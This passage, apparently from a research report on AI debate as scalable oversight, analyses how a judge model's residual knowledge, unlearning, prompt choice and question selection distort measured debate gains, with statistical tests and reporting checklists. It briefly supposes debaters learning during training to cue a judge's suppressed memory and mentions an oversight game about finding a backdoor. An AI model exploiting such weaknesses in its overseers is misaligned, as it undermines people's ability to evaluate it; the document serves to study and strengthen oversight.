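The second term is the part of the gain that comes from the judge's memory. It is largest when the debate is poor, because a good debate would have led the judge to many of the remembered answers anyway. The next table compares five judges.

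| Judge's knowledge | d | Baseline | Final accuracy | Gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 40% |
| 20% expressed | 0.7 | 60% | 76% | 16 points | 40% |
| 20% suppressed, then revived | 0.7 | 50% | 76% | 26 points | 52% |
| 20% suppressed, then revived | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 20% |
| 30% expressed, 20% suppressed | 0.7 | 65% | 85% | 20 points | 57% |

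In the fourth row, accuracy rises by 10 points even though the arguments are useless. The judge in the last row has half of the answers stored, but its gain is the same as that of a judge that knows nothing. The gain with both kinds of knowledge is (1 − κ)(d − 1/2) + λ(1 − d), and in this row the two errors cancel. A plausible gain is therefore not evidence that the judge was uninformed.

The second and third judges both finish at 76%, so experimenters can't tell them apart by final accuracy either. To measure the revived share, they can estimate *d* with the final accuracy of an equally capable judge that was never exposed to the facts. If that judge reaches 70% on the same debates and the experimental judge goes from 50% to 76%, the revived share is (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 20%.

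### Judges that lose right answers

The model has so far assumed that a judge keeps what it knows, but a persuasive case for the wrong option may talk it out of a right answer. If it gives up a share ℓ of its known answers and has no suppressed knowledge, then

gain = (1 − κ)(d − 1/2) − κℓ.

If judges get 70% of the questions they don't know right after a debate (d = 0.7), a judge that knows 20% of the answers would have to switch to the wrong answer on 80% of those to cancel the gain, while a judge that knows 80% would have to switch on only 5%. A null result from a well-informed judge is therefore weak evidence that debate is useless. When the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 85% to 79%, the debates could have been useless (d = 0.5) and made them switch on 9% of the answers they knew, or helpful (d = 0.7) and made them switch on 17%.

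Tracking each question separately helps to tell these cases apart. Education researchers do something similar with tests before and after a course. In *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test to the disaggregation*, Smith and Wagner (2018) sort the answers into positive, negative, retained and zero learning and correct the counts for guessing. Here is how 1,000 questions would be sorted for a judge with κ = 0.2, d = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.1.

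| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 460 | 140 |
| Wrong before | 280 | 120 |

The judge did not know the answers to the 400 questions it first got wrong. It got 280 of them right after the debate, so *d* is about 70%. It presumably also guessed right on about 400 other questions and, with the same *d*, should get about 120 of those wrong after the debate. It lost 140 right answers, so about 20 of those were answers it had known.

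This calculation assumes that the first guess doesn't influence the second. To ensure this with a model, experimenters can have it answer in two separate sessions, with the options in a new order each time. They still can't use the table to tell learning from revived memory, since both turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Why a ranking of protocols can reverse

Many experiments compare two protocols instead of measuring the gain from one. If neither protocol revives or destroys any knowledge, expressed knowledge shrinks the difference between them from d₁ − d₂ to (1 − κ)(d₁ − d₂) but doesn't change which one performs better.

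The ranking of two protocols can change if one reminds the judge of more answers than the other. Suppose the judge reaches 70% accuracy with debate and 65% with consultancy on questions whose answers it doesn't know. If debate transcripts remind the judge of 5% of the answers and consultancy transcripts remind it of 25%, the final accuracies are about 72% and 74%. Consultancy, the worse protocol, scores higher because its transcripts remind the judge of more answers.

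Protocols can also differ in how often they lead a judge to abandon correct answers it already knew. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Both did better when a consultant argued for the right answer and much worse when it argued for the wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. Suppose a judge like these knows 60% of the answers and *d* is 0.6 under both protocols. If it abandons 15% of its known answers under consultancy and none under debate, its accuracy is 75% with consultancy and 84% with debate. Debate did protect this judge from bad advice, but a judge without that prior knowledge would score the same under both protocols.

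In one published comparison, the ranking of two oversight methods changed with the strength of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. This procedure beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger tiers of judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get more out of an adversarial exchange.

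The judges' own knowledge is another possible explanation. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its knowledge could hardly affect the result. In a debate, the judge has to choose a side and can use what it knows. If the advisers' agreed answer is right 62% of the time and *d* is 0.5, debate becomes more accurate once the judge knows more than 24% of the answers. Repeating the comparison with judges of equal ability but different knowledge would help decide between the two explanations.

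The results from Jiang and colleagues also show why the baseline must offer the same options as the debate. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right, so tossing a coin between the advisers' answers would score 50%. Their weak judges averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after debate, but the unaided judges apparently chose from every option on the test, so the 30-point difference probably overstates the benefit of debate. The collaborative procedure reached 62.1%, which is better than a coin toss. Always siding with the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6%, though a judge would not know in advance which adviser that was.

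### The gap between judge and critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the most direct evidence that a judge needs to know less than its advisers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who also describe the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, a second copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The consultancy condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for something it thought false.

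The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the claims itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked claims in consultancy | Judge checked claims in debate |
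|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.140 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.014 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.002 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In all five pairs the debaters solved more problems than the judge, so a general difference in ability was not enough for debate to help. Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked fewer claims once a critic had spoken.

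In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. Its test for impossible requests was too weak, but the judge approved it after consultancy. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum for *n* nodes is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out again, tried three nodes with a sum of 3, saw that the sum had to be at least 5 and rejected the program. In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program broke when its input was zero, but the gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero separately. A lack of gain therefore doesn't show that a judge already knew the answers, because a judge can also reject a correct argument.

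Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairs and treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Their tasks also required reasoning more than recall, so the results apply to missing knowledge only by analogy. On the three successful pairs, though, leaving out everything after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. A shorter transcript contains fewer cues that might revive the knowledge removed from an unlearned judge, so it makes sense to try this version first.

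### A stronger judge and a depressed baseline

For the first pair, the researchers also kept every transcript and replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters. They separately tried a simpler prompt that left out the original instructions to distrust the proposer and verify everything.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
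| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

With the original prompt, the stronger judge did much better in consultancy but about the same in debate. Measured against a perfect score of 1, the recovered share fell from 46% to 16%, whereas under the simple model it would stay constant. This is probably because the stronger judge could spot many of the errors that the critic would have pointed out, and the critic didn't help with the rest. The comparison with the model is loose because macro-F1 is not accuracy, but the drop is a reason not to rely on the recovered share to correct for what a judge knows.

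The simpler prompt had an effect like uncovering suppressed knowledge. The smaller judge could already do better in consultancy, but the sceptical instructions led it to reject correct solutions. Debate largely made up for this, so about half of the original gain came from a baseline that was too low. Unlearning can inflate the measured gain in the same way if it leaves the knowledge in place and only makes the judge answer badly when asked plainly. Trying several baseline prompts and using the best one, chosen on separate questions, reduces this risk. The simplest prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, so it isn't always the best choice.

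Jiang and colleagues support the need for a gap with a proof that a judge can be guaranteed to benefit from advisers only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. But they place everyone on a single scale of capability and assume that a judge at the bottom can only guess which adviser is right. That scale can't represent an unlearned or filtered judge, which is supposed to be good at following arguments but ignorant of the answers.

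### Better judgment or more knowledge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A judge with rating J defeats a debater with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − J)/400)).

In debates about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues calculated how often a chain of successively stronger overseers would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, including one about finding a backdoor in a program.

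They regard the debate result as promising, but a judge's rating can rise because the judge knows more answers, and stronger models probably do know more about common misconceptions. Suppose *d* stays at 0.7 while κ grows from 0 to 0.6. Final accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, a gain of about 200 Elo points, although the judge has become no better at using a debate.

Knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Engels and colleagues found a similar trend on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories, where remembering facts helps little. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the judges' ratings were mostly flat. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to plot each judge's gain and baseline accuracy along with its final rating.

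### Mistakes that judge and debaters share

A judge may also have false beliefs, and debaters trained on similar text may have the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

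On two-option questions, for example, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained part of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how this can happen. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate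 than itself. It underrates more accurate models because it can't recognize some of their right answers.

False beliefs can distort the measured gain from debate in either direction. Suppose that a judge firmly believes the wrong answer to 20% of the questions and has no other knowledge, so its baseline is 40%. If d = 0.7 on the other questions and debate corrects none of the false beliefs, the gain is 16 points. If the judge gives up those beliefs easily and reaches 70% on those questions too, the gain is 30 points. The smaller gain is more likely when the debaters share the false belief, because the one arguing for the correct answer then has to defend an answer it believes is false.

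Unlearning or filtering out the right answers would not remove such beliefs. Debaters from a different developer may share fewer of them, but Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. Judges made from the same model by the same unlearning method would probably have even more in common, including their residual knowledge.

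### Claims that survive an informed judge

Residual knowledge damages some conclusions more than others. The next table assumes that the judge keeps every answer it already knows, except where noted.

| Claim | Expressed knowledge | Suppressed knowledge that the transcript revives |
|---|---|---|
| A judge without the relevant knowledge reaches this accuracy | Estimate too high | Estimate too high |
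| Debate helps | A positive gain still supports it | The whole gain may be memory |
| Debate adds this many points | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |
| Debate closes this share of the gap | Roughly right if debate works equally well on known and unknown questions | Estimate too high |
| Debate beats consultancy | Safe unless one of them costs the judge more right answers | Unsafe if one of them revives more |
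| Debate does not help | Weak, because there is little room to improve | Strengthened, because revived memory should have raised the score |

A judge that starts at 60% can therefore still support a claim that debate helps. Experimenters can make the same claim with a judge that starts at 50% only if they show that the transcripts did not revive its knowledge. A null result is more convincing from a judge with suppressed knowledge than from one with expressed knowledge, as long as the judge can follow a debate on other subjects.

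### When recovery by fine-tuning matters

The distortion depends on how much of the judge's stored knowledge the transcript revives, which may be only a small part. If the judge's weights stay fixed during the experiment, knowledge that only fine-tuning can recover does not affect the measured gain. Suppose that fine-tuning on related facts raises such a judge from 50% to 60% on two-option questions, while a control model stays at 50%. About 20% of the answers were then recoverable. If the transcripts revive only a tenth of those answers, λ is 0.02, and the measured gain is too high by 0.6 percentage points when *d* is 0.7 and by 1 point when the debate is useless.

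Training the judge during the experiment can change its baseline. Suppose the judge's knowledge of 20% of the answers is suppressed, and practice at judging other debates restores all of it. If the experimenters compare the judge's final accuracy of 76% with its 50% before training, they will report a gain of 26 points. If they repeat the baseline after training, it will be 60%, and they will report a gain of 16 points. The new baseline includes the knowledge that was suppressed, so the gain is now too low, but the recovered share is back at 40%. The baseline should therefore come from the same version of the judge that reads the test debates.

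Training the debaters can distort the measured benefit even when the judge's weights stay fixed. The training rewards whatever moves the judge towards a debater's answer. If certain details help the judge recall facts it was supposed to lack, the debater with the right answer may learn to mention them, so λ could grow during training. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Experimenters could do so by giving debates from the start and the end of training to both the judge and a model that was never trained on the facts. If the judge's lead in accuracy over the other model is larger on the later debates, the debaters have probably become better at prompting that recall.

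## Setting a tolerance and testing a judge against it

Testing whether a judge's accuracy is significantly above chance can show that it isn't just guessing, but a judge with a non-significant result could still know many of the answers. If a judge gets 55 of 100 two-option questions right, the result isn't significant, because a guesser would do at least that well 18% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from 45% to 65%, and by the guessing formula, the upper end corresponds to knowing almost 30% of the answers.

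A judge is also more likely to pass this test when the experimenters ask fewer questions. With only 20, it could get 14 right, which suggests it knows about 40% of the answers, and still not score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level.

### Testing against a bound

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) discusses the same mistake in the life sciences, where researchers often report "no effect" when their data are only inconclusive. It recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers try to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The same method can be applied to a judge.

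1. Before the test, the experimenters choose a lower and an upper bound around chance, say 45% and 55%.
2. They test the hypothesis that the judge's true accuracy is 55% or more.
3. They test the hypothesis that it is 45% or less.
4. If the data reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the true accuracy lies between the bounds.

This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. If the judge gets 55 out of 100 right, the interval runs from 47% to 63%, so the result is inconclusive. If it gets 510 out of 1,000 right, the interval runs from 48% to 54%, so the judge passes.

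Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers can test against the upper bound alone when only an effect in that direction would matter. Medical researchers use this kind of one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. A one-sided test suits the prompt and retraining checks, where the worry is that the score rises too far. The test of plain baseline accuracy needs both bounds, because a judge that scores far below chance isn't guessing either.

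A judge can score significantly above chance and still pass. If it answers 5,150 of 10,000 two-option questions correctly, it almost certainly has some relevant knowledge, but its true accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 53%. Whether 53% is low enough depends on the experiment.

### From an acceptable error to a tolerance

The tolerance is the most residual knowledge a judge could have without undermining the experiment's conclusion. One way to choose it is to estimate how much knowledge would explain the whole result, then set the tolerance below that. Tomek and colleagues use this approach for a drug that halves a muscle's force. Acidification of about 0.3 pH units could explain the loss, so they suggest bounds of ±0.1. A measured change within those bounds would be too small to explain the whole loss.

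Suppose that experimenters expect debate to raise a judge's accuracy on two-option questions by about 10 points. If the arguments were useless, a transcript that revived the judge's memory of a share λ of the answers would still raise accuracy by λ/2, because the judge would have guessed half of those answers correctly. λ would have to be 0.20 for memory to explain the whole gain. If the experimenters accept a false gain of at most 3 points, λ must be at most 0.06. If the debate were helpful and would bring the judge to 70% without memory, the same λ would add only 1.8 points, so the tolerance is conservative.

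Experimenters who expect a gain of only 3 points can't accept a false gain of the same size. They might allow 1 point, which requires λ to be at most 0.02.

This tolerance is for suppressed knowledge, so experimenters have to apply it to the judge's score after they have tried to elicit that knowledge. A baseline score at chance doesn't show that the judge meets it. For expressed knowledge, allowing an error of 3 points means the judge can know the answers to up to 15% of the questions, if debate brings it to 70% accuracy on the questions it doesn't know.

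A literature search found no published threshold for how much a judge in an oversight experiment may know. For a comparable problem, pharmacologists by convention treat two drugs as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The closest rule for model judges comes from Usami and colleagues, who required that a judge express a preference between two identical answers less than 5% of the time and described this limit as a working rule for their study. Until oversight researchers agree on a standard, they need to set and justify a tolerance for each experiment.

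### How many questions the test needs

Let *p* be the chance level and *m* the excess over chance that a share λ of known answers would produce, so m = λ(1 − p). To test the judge against the upper bound, experimenters need about

n ≈ p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

questions. The 1.645 keeps the risk of passing a judge that is exactly at the tolerance down to 5%. The 0.842 gives a judge with no knowledge an 80% chance of passing. For λ = 0.06, the formula gives these numbers.

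| Options | Chance level | Excess *m* | Questions needed | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3.0 points | about 1,720 | 51.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.5 points | about 570 | 26.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.4 points | about 190 | 11.8% |

More options help because a guesser gets fewer of the answers right by luck. Known answers then add more to the score, and the score itself varies less from one test to the next. Putting 1/k for *p* reduces the formula to

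n ≈ 6.2 / ((k − 1)λ²),

so four options need a third as many questions as two. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. For λ = 0.02, experimenters would need about 5,200 four-option questions.

The additional options have to be plausible, or the judge will eliminate them and the true chance level will be higher than 1/k. Knowledge that helps with four options may also not help with two. A judge might rule out a ship collision at Tarnsund but have no idea whether the cause was corrosion or a crack. If the debate will be about corrosion and the crack, the other two options should be about as hard to reject as those are.

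A test needs far fewer questions if they are free-response with a name or a date as the answer, because the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero. Usami and colleagues' judges preferred neither copy in any of 102 identical pairs, which put the true rate of such preferences below 2.9% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a judge that gets none of 49 free-response questions right has a known share below 6%. This bound applies only to recall, so the judge may still recognize more of the answers when it sees them.

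The formula also gives the smallest tolerance that existing question sets can test. This is about 11% for Deeb and Roger's 157 held-out facts, asked with four options, and about 5% for the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept after removing shortcuts. For the 100 pairs of statements that Carro and colleagues wrote, it would be at least 25%, even if all the pairs were unrelated.

These numbers are for a judge that knows nothing. A judge whose true known share is 3% is within the tolerance but would need about four times as many questions to pass as often as a judge that knows nothing. Testing the lower bound as well, using Lakens's method, means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number of four-option questions needed to about 790.

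### Related questions and repeated answers

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If a filter missed one long article about the Tarnsund bridge, the judge may know who inspected the bridge, when it closed and why. Ten questions about the closure then provide little more information than one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error grows when the calculation allows for groups of related questions. It was 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test. The number of questions needed grows with the square of this ratio, so a test that would need 570 unrelated questions would need about 5,300 with DROP's structure, 2,000 with MGSM's and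 690 with RACE-H's.

Rewordings of one question are related in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty, so 70 questions in eight versions each would count as a sample of 70, not 560. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this resampling automatically.

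Asking a question several times reduces the error from lucky guesses. Averaging a judge's answers over four orders of the options cuts the variance from guessing to a quarter if the judge guesses afresh each time, but doesn't reduce it if the judge always makes the same guess. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random instead, because this can turn a slight lean on each question into a fixed right or wrong answer and make the average less certain.

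Comparing the judge with a never-exposed model instead of with chance adds a second source of error. If the two models' results are uncorrelated, the number of four-option questions needed doubles to about 1,150. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls back to about 570, although the results of two models that are purely guessing won't be that correlated.

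### Picking the best of many prompts

A judge that knows nothing can fail the test by luck if experimenters try many prompts and use its best score. Suppose they try 40 prompts on 570 four-option questions. If the scores vary independently, the best will average about 29%. The highest passing score is 26.5%, so the judge will almost certainly fail.

Choosing the prompt on separate questions avoids this, but the final test then needs its own 570 questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) refine this approach for small question sets in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They fix a shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split the remaining questions into one part for scoring the prompts and one for measuring performance, and average the results so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single lucky split.

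A stricter option is to require the judge to pass with every prompt. This doesn't increase the risk of accepting a judge that knows too much, but it gives a judge with no knowledge 40 chances to fail. To keep that judge's overall chance of passing at 80%, experimenters would need about 1,600 four-option questions.

A bad judge can also pass by luck. Suppose experimenters produce 20 unlearned judges, each exactly at the tolerance, and test them all on the same questions. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The judge they choose needs a final test on questions they did not use to choose it.

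### The trap of dropping the questions a judge got right

When a judge knows some of the answers, dropping every question it got right and running the debates on the rest can make a useless debate look helpful. Suppose a judge that knows nothing answers 1,000 two-option questions. It will get about 500 right by luck, and the experimenters drop those and report a baseline of 0% on the other 500. After a useless debate, the judge guesses again and gets about 250 right. Its accuracy seems to have risen by 50 points, but only because the experimenters dropped the questions it had guessed correctly the first time.

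Repeating the baseline test may not expose the problem, because a judge set to give its most probable answer will repeat its mistakes when it sees the same prompt. This seems to confirm the 0%. Adding a transcript to the prompt changes some of the judge's guesses.

In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) reports a case in which the model Qwen3-4B was trained to predict what short computer programs print. It was tested on 889 programs that it had failed to predict in four attempts each. Before training it got 12 of them right, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. After one round of training, four versions of the model averaged about 13%. On a new exam of 2,340 programs that had not been selected from the model's failures, the same round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Schröder concludes that selection produced most of the first gain. Two further rounds raised accuracy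 on the new exam to 16.7%.

Some well-known question sets were selected in a similar way. GPQA Diamond contains 198 science questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models could answer. The people or models used for screening will score artificially low on the remaining questions. A different judge is less affected, but its score may still be somewhat low if it tends to make the same mistakes.

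Screening is legitimate if experimenters measure the baseline with a separate response. Suppose a judge is given 1,000 two-option questions. On 200 of them it answers correctly 90% of the time, and on the other 800 it guesses.

1. The experimenters ask every question once and drop the 580 that the judge gets right.
2. About 420 remain, of which the judge really knows about 20.
3. They ask the 420 again in a new session, with the options in a different order. The judge gets about 218 right, or 52%.
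4. They use 52% as the baseline for the debates.

Screening has cut the known share from 16% to about 4%, and the baseline is accurate. But screening doesn't remove suppressed knowledge, and it increases the share of questions on which the judge firmly believes a wrong answer. If a judge believes the wrong answer to 200 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the rest, its new baseline after screening will be about 33%. Dropping all questions that the judge answers the same way in every order, whether right or wrong, avoids this problem. Again, the baseline must come from fresh responses.

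### When a judge fails

Experimenters can keep all the questions and report results separately for those the judge seemed to know and those it didn't. Sorting by the baseline answers creates the same problem, because accuracy can only rise in a group of wrong answers and only fall in a group of right ones. They need to sort by a separate set of responses, or by something other than the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* grouped human judges by their general beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. The benefit evidently didn't depend on starting with the accepted view.

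Another remedy is to run the same debates with matched judges that differ in what they know. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used a naive judge that saw only the question and an expert judge that saw the full text to estimate the worst and best possible performance. For stored knowledge, the judges could be two copies of one model, one trained with the relevant documents and the other without them. If one judge knows 10% of the answers and gains 18 points from debate, while the other knows 50% and gains 10, a straight line through the two results gives a gain of 20 points for a judge that knows nothing. This estimate assumes that debate works equally well on known and unknown questions and that neither judge loses right answers.

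Comparing the judge with one that was never exposed to the relevant information can account for suppressed knowledge, which sorting questions by the judge's answers can't do. This comparison is the best remedy when an unexposed judge exists, although training one may cost more than the rest of the experiment.

If the judge's only fault is expressed knowledge, the easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. Experimenters can report that debate helped this judge, but not that a judge without the relevant knowledge would reach the same accuracy.

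### The checks in order of cost

The table starts with the check that takes the fewest resources. Experimenters should set the tolerance first. The never-exposed model can be an older one if no closer model is available.

| Step | Check | Result that stops the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the independent questions | Too few to test the tolerance |
| 2 | Measure baseline accuracy in several option orders, and accuracy from the options alone | The 90% interval for the baseline extends beyond the bounds |
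| 3 | Add a source text that contains the answers | The judge misses a minimum score set in advance |
| 4 | Try changed prompts and a neutral text on the topic | The judge's lead over the never-exposed model could exceed the tolerance |
| 5 | Probe the activations | None; a higher score than the never-exposed model's is a reason to repeat step 4 with more prompts |
| 6 | Retrain on related facts and test on others | The lead could exceed the tolerance and the experiment will train the judge |
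| 7 | Hold trial debates on neighbouring subjects | The judge does no better than without the debate |

A result that stops the procedure doesn't prove that the judge knows too much. At steps 2, 4 and 6, the interval may be too wide, and more questions may narrow it enough to decide. If the estimate itself is beyond the tolerance, the experimenters need a different judge or one of the remedies above.

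Step 3 comes early because a judge can pass a test of ignorance and still be useless. With a strict prompt, one of Usami and colleagues' judges never preferred either of two identical answers, but it chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time. The judge failed because the researchers required a lower confidence limit of at least 75%.

A probe can't settle by itself whether a judge has the relevant knowledge, partly because technical choices affect its score. Dingeto found that on Gemma 3, where a few activations are much larger than the rest, the probe picked the right answer only 39% of the time, no better than some models did on questions they didn't know. Its accuracy rose to 74% after he put all the activations on a common scale.

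If the judge's weights will stay fixed, a failure at step 6 should be reported but is not a reason to stop. If the experiment will train an unlearned judge, it makes sense to do step 6 right after step 1, because many unlearned models fail it.

A judge has to pass several tests, and each added test makes it more likely that a judge that knows nothing will fail at least one. If such a judge has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only 51% of the time. Using about 1,000 four-option questions per test raises the chance to 95% for each test and 86% for all three.

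### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the result for themselves if the paper gives:

- the tolerance, the false gain from which the experimenters derived it, and whether they fixed it before testing;
- the number of questions and of independent groups of questions, with standard errors that allow for the grouping;
- the judge's scores with the options alone, with the question and with a source text, all from the version of the judge that read the debates;
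- the upper limit on the known share after each check, in addition to any p-value;
- the number of prompts, probe layers, training settings and candidate judges that the experimenters tried, and the questions they used to choose among them;
- the rule for dropping questions, and a baseline from fresh responses to those that remained;
- the results of every check on a model that certainly has the knowledge and on one that certainly lacks it;
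- the judge's answer to each question before and after the debate, so that others can count how many right answers it gained and lost.
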